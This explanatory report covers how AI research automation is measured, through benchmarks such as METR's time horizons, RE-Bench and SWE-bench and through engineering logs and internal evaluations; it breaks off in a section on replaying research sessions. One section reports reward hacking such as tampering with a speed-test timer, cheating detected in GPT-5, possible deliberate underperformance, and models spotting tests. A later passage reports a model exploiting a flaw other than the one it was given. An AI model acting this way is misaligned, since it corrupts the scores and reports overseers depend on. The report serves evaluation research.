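# Real engineering logs and synthetic benchmarks as measures of AI research automation

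## What is being measured, and the two ways of measuring it

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development work that people used to do. It ranges from engineers accepting a few lines of code that a model suggests to teams of AI agents choosing, running and interpreting experiments while people watch. Companies and outside evaluators have two main ways to measure how far this automation has progressed. One is to test models on a synthetic benchmark, a fixed set of tasks prepared in advance and scored by a set rule. The other is to study engineering logs, the records that ordinary work leaves behind, such as code changes, reviews and sessions with AI tools.

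*When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the building of a model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the computing infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the work into stages. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn better if its training text held fewer duplicate pages. She first has to choose this idea over others competing for the same machines. Somebody then writes a filter, debugs it and prepares two versions of the data. The experiment runs across many machines, and somebody has to notice when jobs fail and restart them. Finally, a person or a model has to judge whether the difference in results is a real effect or noise.

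An AI system may be good at one of these stages and poor at the next. Anthropic describes a similar progression in its employees' careers, from newcomers who fix a broken export button, to more experienced engineers who find out why a network slows down under load, to the most senior people, who decide what a team should build next quarter.

Measuring automation matters because faster AI research could bring both the benefits and the dangerous capabilities of AI sooner, while the institutions that have to respond move no faster. Automation could also leave fewer people who understand how a company builds its models. Chan and colleagues list decisions that depend on the data. A company has to know whether human review is keeping up with what its AI systems produce, and whether to put more money into safety research. A government has to decide what companies must report and whether to require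 a minimum level of human involvement. Some companies also tie safety measures to the degree of automation. Anthropic, for example, has an early warning threshold, which METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, mentions in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

### Task speed-up, researcher uplift and research speed-up

People in this debate use "productivity" to mean three different quantities, and a number that is unremarkable for one would be startling for another.

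Task speed-up is how many times faster a single task goes with AI than without it. For example, the task speed-up is four if a bug fix takes two hours by hand and half an hour with a coding agent, which is an AI system that writes, runs and edits code over many steps with little direction.

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises one researcher's total useful output across the whole job. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay about one of Anthropic's models, Ryan Greenblatt makes this precise by imagining a company that can either keep its AI tools or give them up and have all its staff work X times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. The uplift is the X at which the company would be indifferent between the two options. Greenblatt distinguishes this from having X times as many staff, which would be worth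 much less.

Research speed-up is the factor by which AI raises the pace of a company's AI progress, with computing power counted as a separate input. A speed-up of two means a year's worth of improvement takes six months.

A large speed-up on a task can come with a much smaller speed-up in research, and most of the loss occurs at two steps. One is the step from a single task to the researcher's overall work. METR (2026), in a note on task substitution, gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Each takes an hour, so she finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. If she still splits her time evenly, she now finishes four documents and eight pull requests. Her old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a gain of 33%.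 Her new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value is between these two figures, and is 41% if value is the square root of documents times pull requests. All three gains are well below the doubling in speed on pull requests.

The three measures also differ more when the tool is stronger. When AI cuts a pull request from five hours to one, the same calculation gives gains of 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. Asking engineers how long this week's work would have taken without AI measures the gain on the new tasks, which tends to be the highest of the three.

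The gap can be far wider than this, because people start doing things with AI that would not have been worth doing without it. METR calls an extreme case a "Cadillac task". Kwa (2026) gives examples from METR, including redoing a project's whole statistical method for one sanity check. That might take days by hand, so the task speed-up is enormous, but the work contributes little to the research. METR points out that with enough substitution of this kind, the speed-up on observed tasks can be arbitrarily high while the gain in value is arbitrarily small. Kwa's note also gives a formula for inferring researcher uplift from code output.

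Coding is also only part of a researcher's job, alongside thinking, writing, running experiments and talking to colleagues. If every piece of code requires a fixed amount of this other work, a researcher who spends half her time coding could at most double her output, even if coding took no time. Kwa treats this strict bottleneck as one end of a range. At the other end, extra code can replace some of the other work, so the limit is looser. Which end is closer to the truth is an empirical question.

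The effect also shrinks between the researcher and the company, because researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that labour and computing power each limit how useful the other can be. In Redwood Research's rough model, the pace of AI research and development is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. That pace accounts for only part of AI progress. Greenblatt estimates that about a third comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not make any larger.

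The engineer whose pull requests went five times faster produced 2.2 times as much value. If a whole company gained as much and its computing power stayed the same, its research and development would go about 1.6 times faster and its overall AI progress about 1.4 times faster. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible too, which would put the last figure between 1.2 and 1.5. These results depend on guessed exponents, but with any of them, a fivefold speedup on the task speeds up the company's overall AI progress by 50% or less.

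Companies like to publish the share of their code that AI writes, but this share is none of the three quantities. People still spend time gathering the context they need to instruct the AI, and Redwood Research warns that it is hard to turn such a share into an estimate of uplift.

### What benchmarks hold fixed

In a typical benchmark, the model receives a written task, a computer environment to work in, and a limit on time or money, and a program scores the result. Every model gets the same task from the same starting point, so benchmarks are easy to repeat and good for comparing models. Outsiders can also check the results if they have the tasks.

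The same features make the tasks unlike most work. METR (2026) says that its own benchmark tasks have clear goals and require little background knowledge of a particular codebase. A newcomer to a company's code has neither advantage. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that tasks in real workplaces are connected to other tasks and other people, and that it is sometimes unclear what needs doing. In addition, any task that a program can grade can also be used for training, and AI companies train their models heavily on such tasks. METR concludes that it is hard to build gradable tasks that do not overstate real-world performance at least somewhat.

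Most benchmarks also test a model working alone, whereas people and models work together at AI companies. METR argues in its note that estimating a research speed-up from a benchmark score requires knowing how long a person spends writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and coding by hand during an AI-assisted task. That information is in logs or screen recordings.

### From ticket to merge

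Following one change shows what the logs contain. Suppose a training program crashes whenever it reads an empty data file. A colleague who runs into the crash opens a ticket, an entry in a shared list of work to do. The ticketing system stores who reported the problem, who took it on, each status change and when it happened, and sometimes a rough estimate of the job's size.

The engineer who takes the ticket edits a separate copy of the code, called a branch. Each time she saves a batch of edits as a commit, the version-control system stores a name, a time, a short message and the lines she added or removed. If she works with a coding agent, its software may keep a full transcript of the session, including her instructions, the files the agent opened, the commands it ran, and the places where she stopped and corrected it.

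When the fix seems to work, she opens a pull request, which asks her colleagues to accept the branch into the shared code. The pull request page shows her description, the changed lines and usually a link to the ticket. Automated tests run and record a pass or a fail. A colleague then reviews the change, may comment on particular lines or send it back, and approves or rejects it. The system records who made each comment and decision, and when. Some companies have added automated review. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer looks for bugs and security flaws in proposed changes before they can merge. If the change is approved, merging adds the branch to the shared code and a permanent entry to the codebase's history, and the ticket closes. Later records may show how well the fix worked, such as a reversal, a new ticket for the same crash or a failure in the live service.

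Almost everything in engineering logs has a time stamp, but none of it records working time. A ticket that is open for three days may take only forty minutes of work, with the rest of the time spent on meetings, nights and waiting for a reviewer. The name on a commit identifies an account, whose owner may not have written any of the code. An experiment that fails early may never become a pull request. The decision to investigate a crash before other problems leaves at most a line in a ticket, so the records cover engineering far better than they cover the choice of what to try.

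Logs have the advantage of recording real work, with crashes that actually happened, real stakes for the company, and the full, tangled codebase. But they lack experimental control. *Defining Productivity*, a teaching chapter on research into software work, gives the example of a manager who announces that pull requests per week rose by 20% after the team adopted an AI assistant. The chapter objects that the team's membership, its planning, or the maturity of the code may have changed in the same months. Without a comparable group that did not get the assistant, the manager cannot tell whether the assistant caused the increase.

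### Trials on real work

Stol and Fitzgerald, in *Guidelines for Conducting Software Engineering Research*, explain why every study design involves this trade-off. Researchers want to control behaviour precisely, observe it in a realistic setting and generalise over many people, but they cannot maximise all three at once because each act of control disturbs the setting. Stol and Fitzgerald compare a laboratory experiment to a clean room and a field study, in which the researcher only observes, to a jungle. They compare a field experiment to a nature reserve, because the researcher adds some control to a natural setting.

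A randomised trial on real work is a field experiment of this kind. Developers list tasks they would have done anyway, and each task is randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. This splits hard and easy tasks roughly evenly between the two groups, so if one group is finished much sooner, AI is the likely cause. The tasks and codebase are as real as in the logs, and the comparison is nearly as clean as in a benchmark. However, developers must do some of their work without AI. Skilled developers are also expensive to recruit, and a trial with few of them provides little evidence about others. The trial covers only the listed tasks, and if developers write the list with AI in mind, it will lean towards work that AI has made easier. A trial of individual tasks also leaves out the company's supply of computing power.

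Some designs fall between real logs and synthetic benchmarks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with either an older or a newer Claude model. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. The task is fixed, as in a benchmark, but a person works on it with the model. Because the pilot compares two models, it cannot by itself measure the gain over having no AI.

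### How a measure can mislead

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what people want it to measure. Lines of code have little construct validity as a measure of productivity, because improving a program can reduce the count. According to *Defining Productivity*, Apple counted its programmers' lines in the early 1980s, and Bill Atkinson, who wrote the QuickDraw graphics library, reported minus 2,000 lines on his timesheet after replacing a long piece of code with a shorter, faster one.

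A selection effect is a distortion that occurs when the people or tasks in a study differ from those outside it. Trials of coding tools are prone to this. In an update on its own experiments, METR (2026) reports that some developers refuse to take part because they do not want to work without AI. If AI helps these developers most, the trial will understate the speed-up. An average over logged agent sessions can overstate it, because people tend to open a coding agent for the jobs it does well.

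Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once people treat it as a target. A team that rewards merged pull requests gives its engineers a reason to split one change into five trivial ones and to put off difficult work that would yield a single pull request after a month. The count goes up while the work stays the same or gets worse. Coding agents make this easier because engineers can now produce another small change with very little effort.

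## Research-task benchmarks and how they saturated

A research-task benchmark is a set of research tasks that one person could finish in hours or days. METR's RE-Bench has seven such tasks in machine-learning research engineering, each meant to take a human expert about eight hours. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of such tests, gives two examples. In one, a model must fine-tune GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, into a chatbot. In the other, it must write a custom GPU kernel, a small program for the graphics chips that run AI models.

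Neither task has a single right answer. One chatbot can be slightly better than another, and one kernel slightly faster, so a pass-or-fail score would lose most of the information. The scoring program gives each attempt a number that rises with the quality of the result, and METR compares the models with human machine-learning engineers on the same tasks. For analyses that still need a pass or a fail, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, chose a threshold by hand for each task with a continuous score, and a lower threshold would make the same attempts look more successful.

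If a researcher suspects that duplicate pages in the training data are harming her model, a task in the style of RE-Bench would cover writing the filter, running a small comparison and improving the result. Someone else would already have chosen the idea, set up the machine and decided what counts as an improvement. The task would also end after a working day, so it would include few of the problems that arise over the course of a large training run, such as machines failing overnight.

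Two other benchmarks, both from OpenAI, test related work. MLE-bench reuses past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, so a model's entry can be ranked against those of the people who competed. In PaperBench, a model has to write code from scratch that reproduces a published paper, and a second model grades the code against a detailed list of requirements.

CORE-Bench tests an easier skill. A model receives the code and data behind a published paper, reruns everything and checks that the results match. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and Anthropic reports that they saturated the benchmark, scoring close to 100%, fifteen months later. Scores on SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports, rose from low single digits to saturation in two years. Anthropic reasonably calls reproducing research a prerequisite for doing original research, but a saturated CORE-Bench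 cannot measure progress beyond that prerequisite.

### How the time horizon works

A score of 60% on one benchmark isn't comparable to 60% on another, and neither score can go above 100%. METR's time horizon instead measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time of tasks that the model completes half the time.

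Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks. The shortest 66, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take people between one and thirty seconds. Another 97 come from the HCAST collection and take from a minute to about thirty hours. The remaining seven are the RE-Bench tasks. Among the longer tasks, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour. A typical eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies thirty times faster by writing custom kernels.

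METR then pays people to do the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

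Next, METR runs each model on the tasks inside a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it. Each task gets six independent runs. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the last step, which is to fit a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. In symbols, the chance of success on a task of length t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

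where h and b are numbers chosen to fit the model's results. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b of about 0.86. At that value, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 12% of twenty-hour tasks. In practice, failures are less evenly spread across tasks. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

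A 50% success rate is poor for work that nobody will check. METR does not publish a 99% time horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

In the original study, the leading models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was around 50 minutes. Anthropic puts the more recent doubling time at about four months.

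The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon is also based on how long tasks take people who are new to the codebase. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained it. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer about half an hour to an hour and a half. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do an experienced employee's day of work. Models also did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as ones with limited resources or an environment that changes during the task.

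### Where the tasks ran out

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be around 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She still did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

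METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next major model, during a limited period in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the result to its public chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

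To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. METR (2026) acknowledged that even after it enlarged its collection in January 2026, it had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. With so few failures, a horizon of 20 hours and one of 50 hours predict nearly the same results. That is why the interval for Mythos Preview is lopsided, running from about half the estimate to more than three times the estimate. The result is good evidence that the model can do long, well-specified tasks, but it gives very little indication of how much longer the tasks could be before it usually failed.

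Small decisions in the analysis also begin to matter. METR (2026), in a note on modelling assumptions, reports that correcting one statistical setting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less. Cotra adds that human completion times are most often guesses for the longest tasks.

METR publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders have been able to test how much its results depend on these guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) treats the human times as uncertain rather than known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still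 change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether doubling the time horizon represents the same amount of progress at every length. He drops the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and refits the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He finds that difficulty barely increases between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in horizons may have come from models crossing this range, and the same data provide little evidence about tasks that take several days. The trend is still more reliable than any single horizon estimate,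 at least over the lengths that METR has measured well.

### The cost of harder tasks

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but people must complete each one to establish how long it takes. METR's original study used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Fifty new 32-hour tasks, with two successful timings each, would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, more than the whole original study, even if every attempt succeeded. On the longer tasks in that study, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. At that rate, METR would need about 195 attempts to get the 100 timings.

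If models' time horizons double every four months and a task collection takes eight months to build, horizons will have quadrupled by the time it is finished. Each evaluation then takes METR at least one to two weeks, because the software breaks, tasks need repair and people have to review suspicious runs. Using expert estimates of task length would save most of the human hours, but would involve more guesswork in the part of the range that matters most.

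In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present a new set of measurements that METR produced in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker on work that requires judgement. METR's researchers found none of the new AI evaluations that models designed clearly useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

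These tasks come closer to testing the part of research that RE-Bench leaves out, such as choosing which idea to pursue. They are less convenient to score, because a person has to read each evaluation that a model designs, and two readers may disagree about whether it is good. But tasks that a program can check tend to overstate models' abilities, because companies train on them.

There is disagreement about how much such tasks overstate models' abilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their own internal work. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. However, the METR-style horizons are extrapolated from an index of general capability rather than measured on METR's tasks, so extrapolation errors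 may explain some of the gap. Even so, a gap close to this size would make it unsafe to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to a model.

### Anthropic's tests of its own models

A test without a maximum score avoids one kind of saturation. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. The code must pass the same correctness checks each time. The model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

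This is strong evidence of improvement at optimising code towards a fixed goal. But the 52 compares the running times of two versions of a program, so it is not a task speed-up, and neither is the 13 obtained by dividing it by the human figure. Calculating the task speed-up would require knowing how long a person takes to reach the same 52-fold gain. The human figure is what somebody achieves in a day or less, and a person with several weeks might go much further.

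The starting code must also have been slow to allow a gain this large. Engineers have already tuned the code that trains a company's largest models, so a similar gain there is very unlikely. Anthropic also picked the goal of faster code in advance. In a real project, somebody would first have to notice that slow code was holding up the research.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment that left more of the decisions to the models. Several Claude agents worked in parallel on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared what they found with each other. The floor of the score was the performance of the weak supervisor on its own, and the ceiling was that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The result was the share of the gap between them that a method recovered:

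gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. In the example above, these results would correspond to 64.6% accuracy for the researchers and 79.4% for the agents.

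The difference is large, and the agents designed every experiment themselves. But they used about 800 hours, while two people working ordinary hours for a week put in about 80 between them. The agents' time cost only about $22.50 an hour, so the comparison is better evidence of what a company could buy with a modest budget than of agents having better ideas than researchers.

People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. That mattered a great deal, because the agents could use a numerical score after each experiment to see whether they were getting closer, and many research questions offer no such signal. Anthropic adds that the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size it uses in its products. This could be because the method fits the small test unusually well, or because it is sound but works only on small models. The agents also worked on only one problem, which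 is too few to show how often they would succeed on others.

### Training for the test and cheating on it

A benchmark score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with research ability. The simplest is contamination, where the tasks or their answers get into a model's training data. CORE-Bench and MLE-bench are exposed to this because they draw on published papers and past competitions. METR keeps most of its tasks private. When it tests an open-weight model, which anyone can download, it looks for a hosting company that will not retain the data. The drawback is that outsiders cannot inspect most of the tasks, though they can recalculate METR's results.

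Even when a benchmark's tasks are private, a company can train on similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the 14 tasks in the range that decided the leading models' horizons were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning engineering, and that a company could buy more training material of both kinds. With so few tasks, solving one or two more could lengthen a horizon considerably. Companies have commercial reasons to train for these skills, and the essay does not accuse them of doing it for the sake of METR's chart. The skills would be real, but the longer horizon would be a poor guide to how well the model does other research work.

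Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring rule without doing the work the rule was meant to reward. For example, it might tamper with the timer in a test of code speed. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, then has several people review them and correct the scores. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR detected many cases of cheating when it evaluated GPT-5.

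Scores could in principle also be too low, if a model recognised a test and deliberately held back. METR reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning and found this unlikely for that model, but it may become harder to rule out. In a study described in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) found that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because something about the environment looks fake.

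## Tests built from real engineering records

Evaluators can take benchmark tasks from work people have already done instead of inventing them. The records of an ordinary bug fix contain most of what such a test needs. The ticket describes the problem, the version history holds the code from before the fix, and the merged pull request contains a solution the project accepted.

### SWE-bench and its successor

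SWE-bench, released in 2023, builds its problems from the public records of open-source software. Each problem combines a resolved issue from one of 12 Python projects with the pull request that resolved it, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). If the issue were the first section's example of a crash on an empty data file, the model would receive the report and the old code, and would have to write its own fix.

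The model's score depends on two sets of tests that it cannot see. One set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. For example, a test might load an empty file and check that the program keeps running. The other set passes before and after a correct fix, and catches changes that break something else. The model solves the problem only if every test passes.

Developers wrote these issues and tests for each other, and many make poor exam questions. Some tests check for details that the issue never mentions, and some fail for unrelated reasons, such as the wrong version of Python. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then widely reported scores on this version when they released models.

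By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. One problem concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, which the issue does not mention, so an otherwise correct solution fails if it gives the function any other name. Another problem comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs in the mathematics library SymPy. The problem description mentions only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three.

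About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved all the other problems and none of these would score about 84%, not far above the best score at the time.

A model can pass a faulty test if it has already seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the problem description doesn't mention. The model's written reasoning includes the correct suggestion that Django, the software being fixed, may have added the parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe what GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash knew about the benchmark. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, and in one case Gemini needed only the task's ID.

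OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but later withdrew that recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review by AI agents under human supervision found faults in 27.4% of tasks, and a separate review by engineers found them in 34.1%.

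If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. That is possible because some faults make a task easier. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was inadequate testing, which lets an incomplete fix pass. Faults can therefore raise or lower the score, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than reported.

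Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "flawed". The early rise in scores from low single digits was far too large for faulty tests to explain, though memorised answers may have contributed. A difference of a few points between today's leading models could easily come from faulty tests or memorised answers.

### Code that passes the tests but would not be merged

Even perfect tests would show only that the code works. A project's maintainers, who decide what to merge, also need to be able to read a change and build on it later.

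METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 tasks from its trial with open-source developers. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code that passed all of the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

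This pass rate is close to what METR's time horizon predicts. With a horizon of 50 minutes, the curve in the previous section gives a success rate of about 41% on a 1.3-hour task. The comparison is inexact because these times come from people who already knew the code. But it suggests that METR's benchmark tasks were not much easier than real ones when a program did the grading.

METR then read 15 of the agent's pull requests to see whether the projects could merge them without substantial extra work. None met that standard. Only four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and two had other quality problems. One did not implement the core function correctly.

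METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each of the four agent drafts that had passed, about a third of the time the average task had originally taken. An engineer who started from such a draft might therefore still save time, depending on how long she spent instructing the agent and reading its code.

Four is a very small sample. Even if maintainers would merge half of all code that passes the tests, they would reject four submissions in a row about one time in sixteen. The projects also have stricter standards than most software, and METR used a basic agent. On the other hand, METR chose tasks with many tests, and such tasks may be more clearly defined than usual.

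METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger study, in which the reviewers were four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models for 95 of the benchmark's problems, along with 47 of the original human fixes. They did not know whether a person or a model had written the code.

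The maintainers approved only 68% of the human fixes, although their projects had merged them all. To adjust for the strictness and inconsistency of the reviews, METR divides each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points without it. Together, the two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the problems but received approval on only about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would reject a little over 40% of the code that passes the tests, which METR describes as roughly half.

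METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 68% approval rate for human fixes. That rate comes from only 47 fixes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. The existence of a gap is therefore well established, and METR found one in each of the three projects, but there is much less evidence that it is growing. Adjusted approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but when METR kept only the models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

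The maintainers' reasons also show progress that doesn't appear in the approval rates. Maintainers approved Claude Opus 4's code barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. But much of the code that would previously have failed the tests now passed them, and maintainers rejected it only for quality problems, such as being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

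METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual. But the models were also at a disadvantage because each had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the faults. The study also ends with models from 2025, and later ones may do better. Even so, a company whose agent passes 58% of such tests cannot assume that the agent would produce mergeable fixes for 58% of its bug reports.

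### OpenAI's tests from its own research

SWE-bench covers general software, such as web frameworks and testing tools. An AI company can also build tests from its own work. That work is much closer to AI research, and other companies' models are unlikely to have seen it. In December 2025 OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, on OpenAI PRs, which was built from its employees' pull requests, and OpenAI-Proof Q&A, which was built from bottlenecks in its research. By April 2026, when OpenAI assessed GPT-5.5, it was using Monorepo-Bench and a new test built from bugs in research experiments.

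OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, explains why the company dropped Monorepo-Bench and OpenAI-Proof Q&A. Monorepo-Bench was close to saturation. A review found that some OpenAI-Proof Q&A problems could not be solved under test conditions, which made low scores hard to interpret.

A real engineering problem can easily become unsolvable by accident when it is turned into a test. For example, if engineers fixed a stalled training run by inspecting the live machines or asking the colleague who had set them up, a test that supplies only the saved files leaves out the information they needed.

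The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation has 41 real research bugs that took experienced researchers hours to days to solve. OpenAI chose debugging because bugs waste computing power and delay the testing of ideas. In the earlier example of a researcher who removes duplicate pages from her training data, a bug might stop the filter from removing anything. Both of her models would then train on the same data, and she might abandon a good idea because the results showed no difference.

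The evaluation also includes six tasks in which the model must rediscover problems that OpenAI had found in real experiments, either misbehaviour by AI models or faulty training environments. The model gets no hint about what to look for. This matters because asking a model to debug an experiment already reveals that something is wrong.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported a score of 78.05%, or 32 of the 41 bugs. This was a meaningful improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, but still below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability in AI self-improvement, a category in its policy on dangerous capabilities.

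The score counts bugs rather than hours. In a hypothetical case where the 32 solved bugs had taken researchers four hours each and the nine unsolved ones 24 hours each, the model would have solved 78% of the bugs but covered only 37% of the debugging time. The actual share of debugging time could well be below 78%, since the bugs the model failed to solve are probably harder than average for people too. The sample is also so small that a score of 32 out of 41 is compatible with a true success rate from about 63% to 88%, and a better model could improve on Astra's score by at most nine bugs.

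Outsiders cannot inspect these bugs the way OpenAI's engineers inspected SWE-bench. Keeping the bugs private does not fully prevent contamination, because a company that trains models on its own code and documents could include the fixes by mistake.

OpenAI had a related problem with ExploitBench, a public security test that reuses known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to break in. OpenAI also built a version with only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends. The same approach would work for research bugs, but a company would need fresh bugs for each new model, and scores on different sets of bugs would be hard to compare.

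### Replaying decisions from research sessions

In the tests so far, the model has to solve a problem that somebody has already identified. Anthropic tried to measure a form of judgement, deciding what to do next in an ongoing investigation. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude Code, its coding agent, on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing or why a model had done badly on a benchmark.

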